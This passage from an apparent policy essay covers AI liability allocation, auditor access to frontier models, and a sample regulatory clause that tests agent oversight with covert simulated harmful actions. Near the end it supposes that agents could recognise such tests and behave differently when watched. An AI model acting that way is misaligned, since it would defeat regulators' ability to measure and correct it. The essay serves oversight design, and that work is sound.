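A developer shapes what a model can do, and a deployer decides what to use it for. The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm, and it gives victims no new right to sue. Illinois's law doesn't give them one either, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. Making both liable would help victims, but the companies would still have to agree on how to divide the liability.

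If the law leaves the division of losses to contracts, the stronger party will often decide it. In the earlier example, an employer with a €1.5 million loss could recover only €60,000 from its vendor. A statute could let the victim claim the full amount from any responsible company, then divide the loss among the companies according to what each controlled. The developer would pay for faults in the model, the vendor for faults in the product built on it, and the deployer for ignoring instructions or disabling a safeguard. Contractual caps would not apply to those shares.

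A fixed split would be cheaper than investigating each company's share, which might cost more than a small claim is worth. If the vendor's share were 70 per cent, it would pay €1.05 million of the €1.5 million loss. But the employer would save only 30 cents for each euro of harm it prevented, which would give it less reason to supervise the tool. For large claims, it seems better to divide the loss according to how much control each company had, with a presumption against any company that fails to produce its logs.

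Vendors would pass some of the cost on to their customers by raising prices, and small deployers would find the increase hardest to pay. Part of the increase is desirable, because a risky tool should cost more than a safe one. However, a vendor that can't tell careful customers from careless ones may charge them all the same price.

### Examiners inside the company

All of these designs work better if somebody outside the company can check its claims. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, which only lets examiners send the model inputs and read its outputs. "White-box" access lets them study the model's internal workings and retrain it to reveal dangerous abilities that are normally dormant. "Outside-the-box" access covers information such as code, training data and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues also argue that secure facilities,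 controlled software connections and legal agreements can limit leaks. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and benefits from better access, though their technical case doesn't depend on that.

Anthropic has gone well beyond black-box access. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

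OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

An examiner with this kind of access can find documents that the company would never have thought to submit, so it is harder to satisfy her with well-prepared paperwork. But bank examiners have more power than METR, because they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, while METR can mainly publish what it finds. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their assessors, and no statute requires them to continue the assessments. These arrangements therefore fall short of the independent auditing in Burnat and Davidson's model, which a vendor can't block.

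Assessors may also become too close to the companies they assess. METR's work depends partly on access to Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier economic research showing that firms can capture the auditors who examine them. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the assessors, paying them from a levy on developers and rotating them every few years.

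Redactions and delays matter most when the findings are bad. If OpenAI released a model on 1 March and its assessor agreed not to publish until 1 April, customers would use the model for a month before learning about a fault. "Confidential information" could also cover much more than trade secrets. When a developer redacts its own published documents, SB 53 requires it to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and to keep the full text for five years. A legislature could extend that duty to assessors' reports, give the regulator an unredacted copy and forbid delaying publication past the model's release.

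Employees must also be able to speak freely to assessors. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. That list doesn't include private assessors, so an employee who warned one, such as METR, might have to rely on other laws or the terms of the agreement for protection.

Small deployers could not host examiners like these, and there may not be enough qualified examiners even for the developers. Small deployers could benefit from published findings about the models inside their tools, but only if the examiners cover more ordinary failures as well as catastrophic risks.

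### One clause rewritten

A frontier developer that lets AI agents write and run code on its own systems could satisfy a duty to "ensure appropriate human oversight", at least on paper, by appointing a supervisor. The clause below would be much harder to satisfy that way. Its numbers are illustrative.

> 1. Every three months, a tester chosen by the regulator must insert 200 simulated harmful actions into the ordinary work of the developer's AI agents, without warning and without causing real harm.
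> 2. The developer's oversight must stop at least 180 of these actions before they would take effect, and must wrongly stop no more than 1 per cent of the agents' harmless actions.
> 3. The developer must name a person who can suspend the agents immediately without anyone's permission, and must not penalise that person for doing so in good faith.
> 4. If the developer misses either limit, its agents must act only with a person's prior approval until it passes a new test. For each week that it breaks this rule, it must pay 1 per cent of its annual revenue.
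> 5. The limits in paragraph 2 expire after one year unless the regulator renews or replaces them.

Luck would affect the results. Oversight with a true catch rate of 90 per cent for harmful actions would fail about 44 per cent of the tests, so a developer would need a higher rate to pass reliably. With a 95 per cent catch rate it would almost never fail, and with 85 per cent it would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. The limit on wrongful stops prevents the developer from passing by blocking everything. If its agents took 50,000 harmless actions a day, the limit would allow 500 wrongful stops, which would take staff about 17 hours to review at two minutes each.

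The named person is there because someone has to decide when to stop the system. Spangler reports that Hochul has said New York could require an AI "kill switch", but it would be of little use if everyone were afraid to use it. Like the radiologist in the mock lawsuit, the named person could be blamed for overruling a machine that turned out to be right. The clause therefore protects her and fines the company.

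The penalty, requiring a person to approve every action, may be too severe for a regulator to use. It would badly slow a company that relies on agents for much of its programming, so the regulator might be tempted to overlook a score of 178. The regulator could start by restricting only the agents that can reach the most sensitive systems. The score would also mean little if the agents learned to recognise the simulations and behaved differently in them.

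An employer with a tool that ranks job applicants would need a much cheaper version. Once a year, the regulator could supply 40 invented applicants whom the tool had ranked too low, and the recruiters would have to put at least 32 of them on the interview list. The employer would name a recruiter who could switch the tool off, and would stop using the rankings if the recruiters failed the test. Recruiters who catch only 70 per cent of such errors in the long run would still pass about one test in nine, so the regulator would need several years of results to be confident about any one employer.
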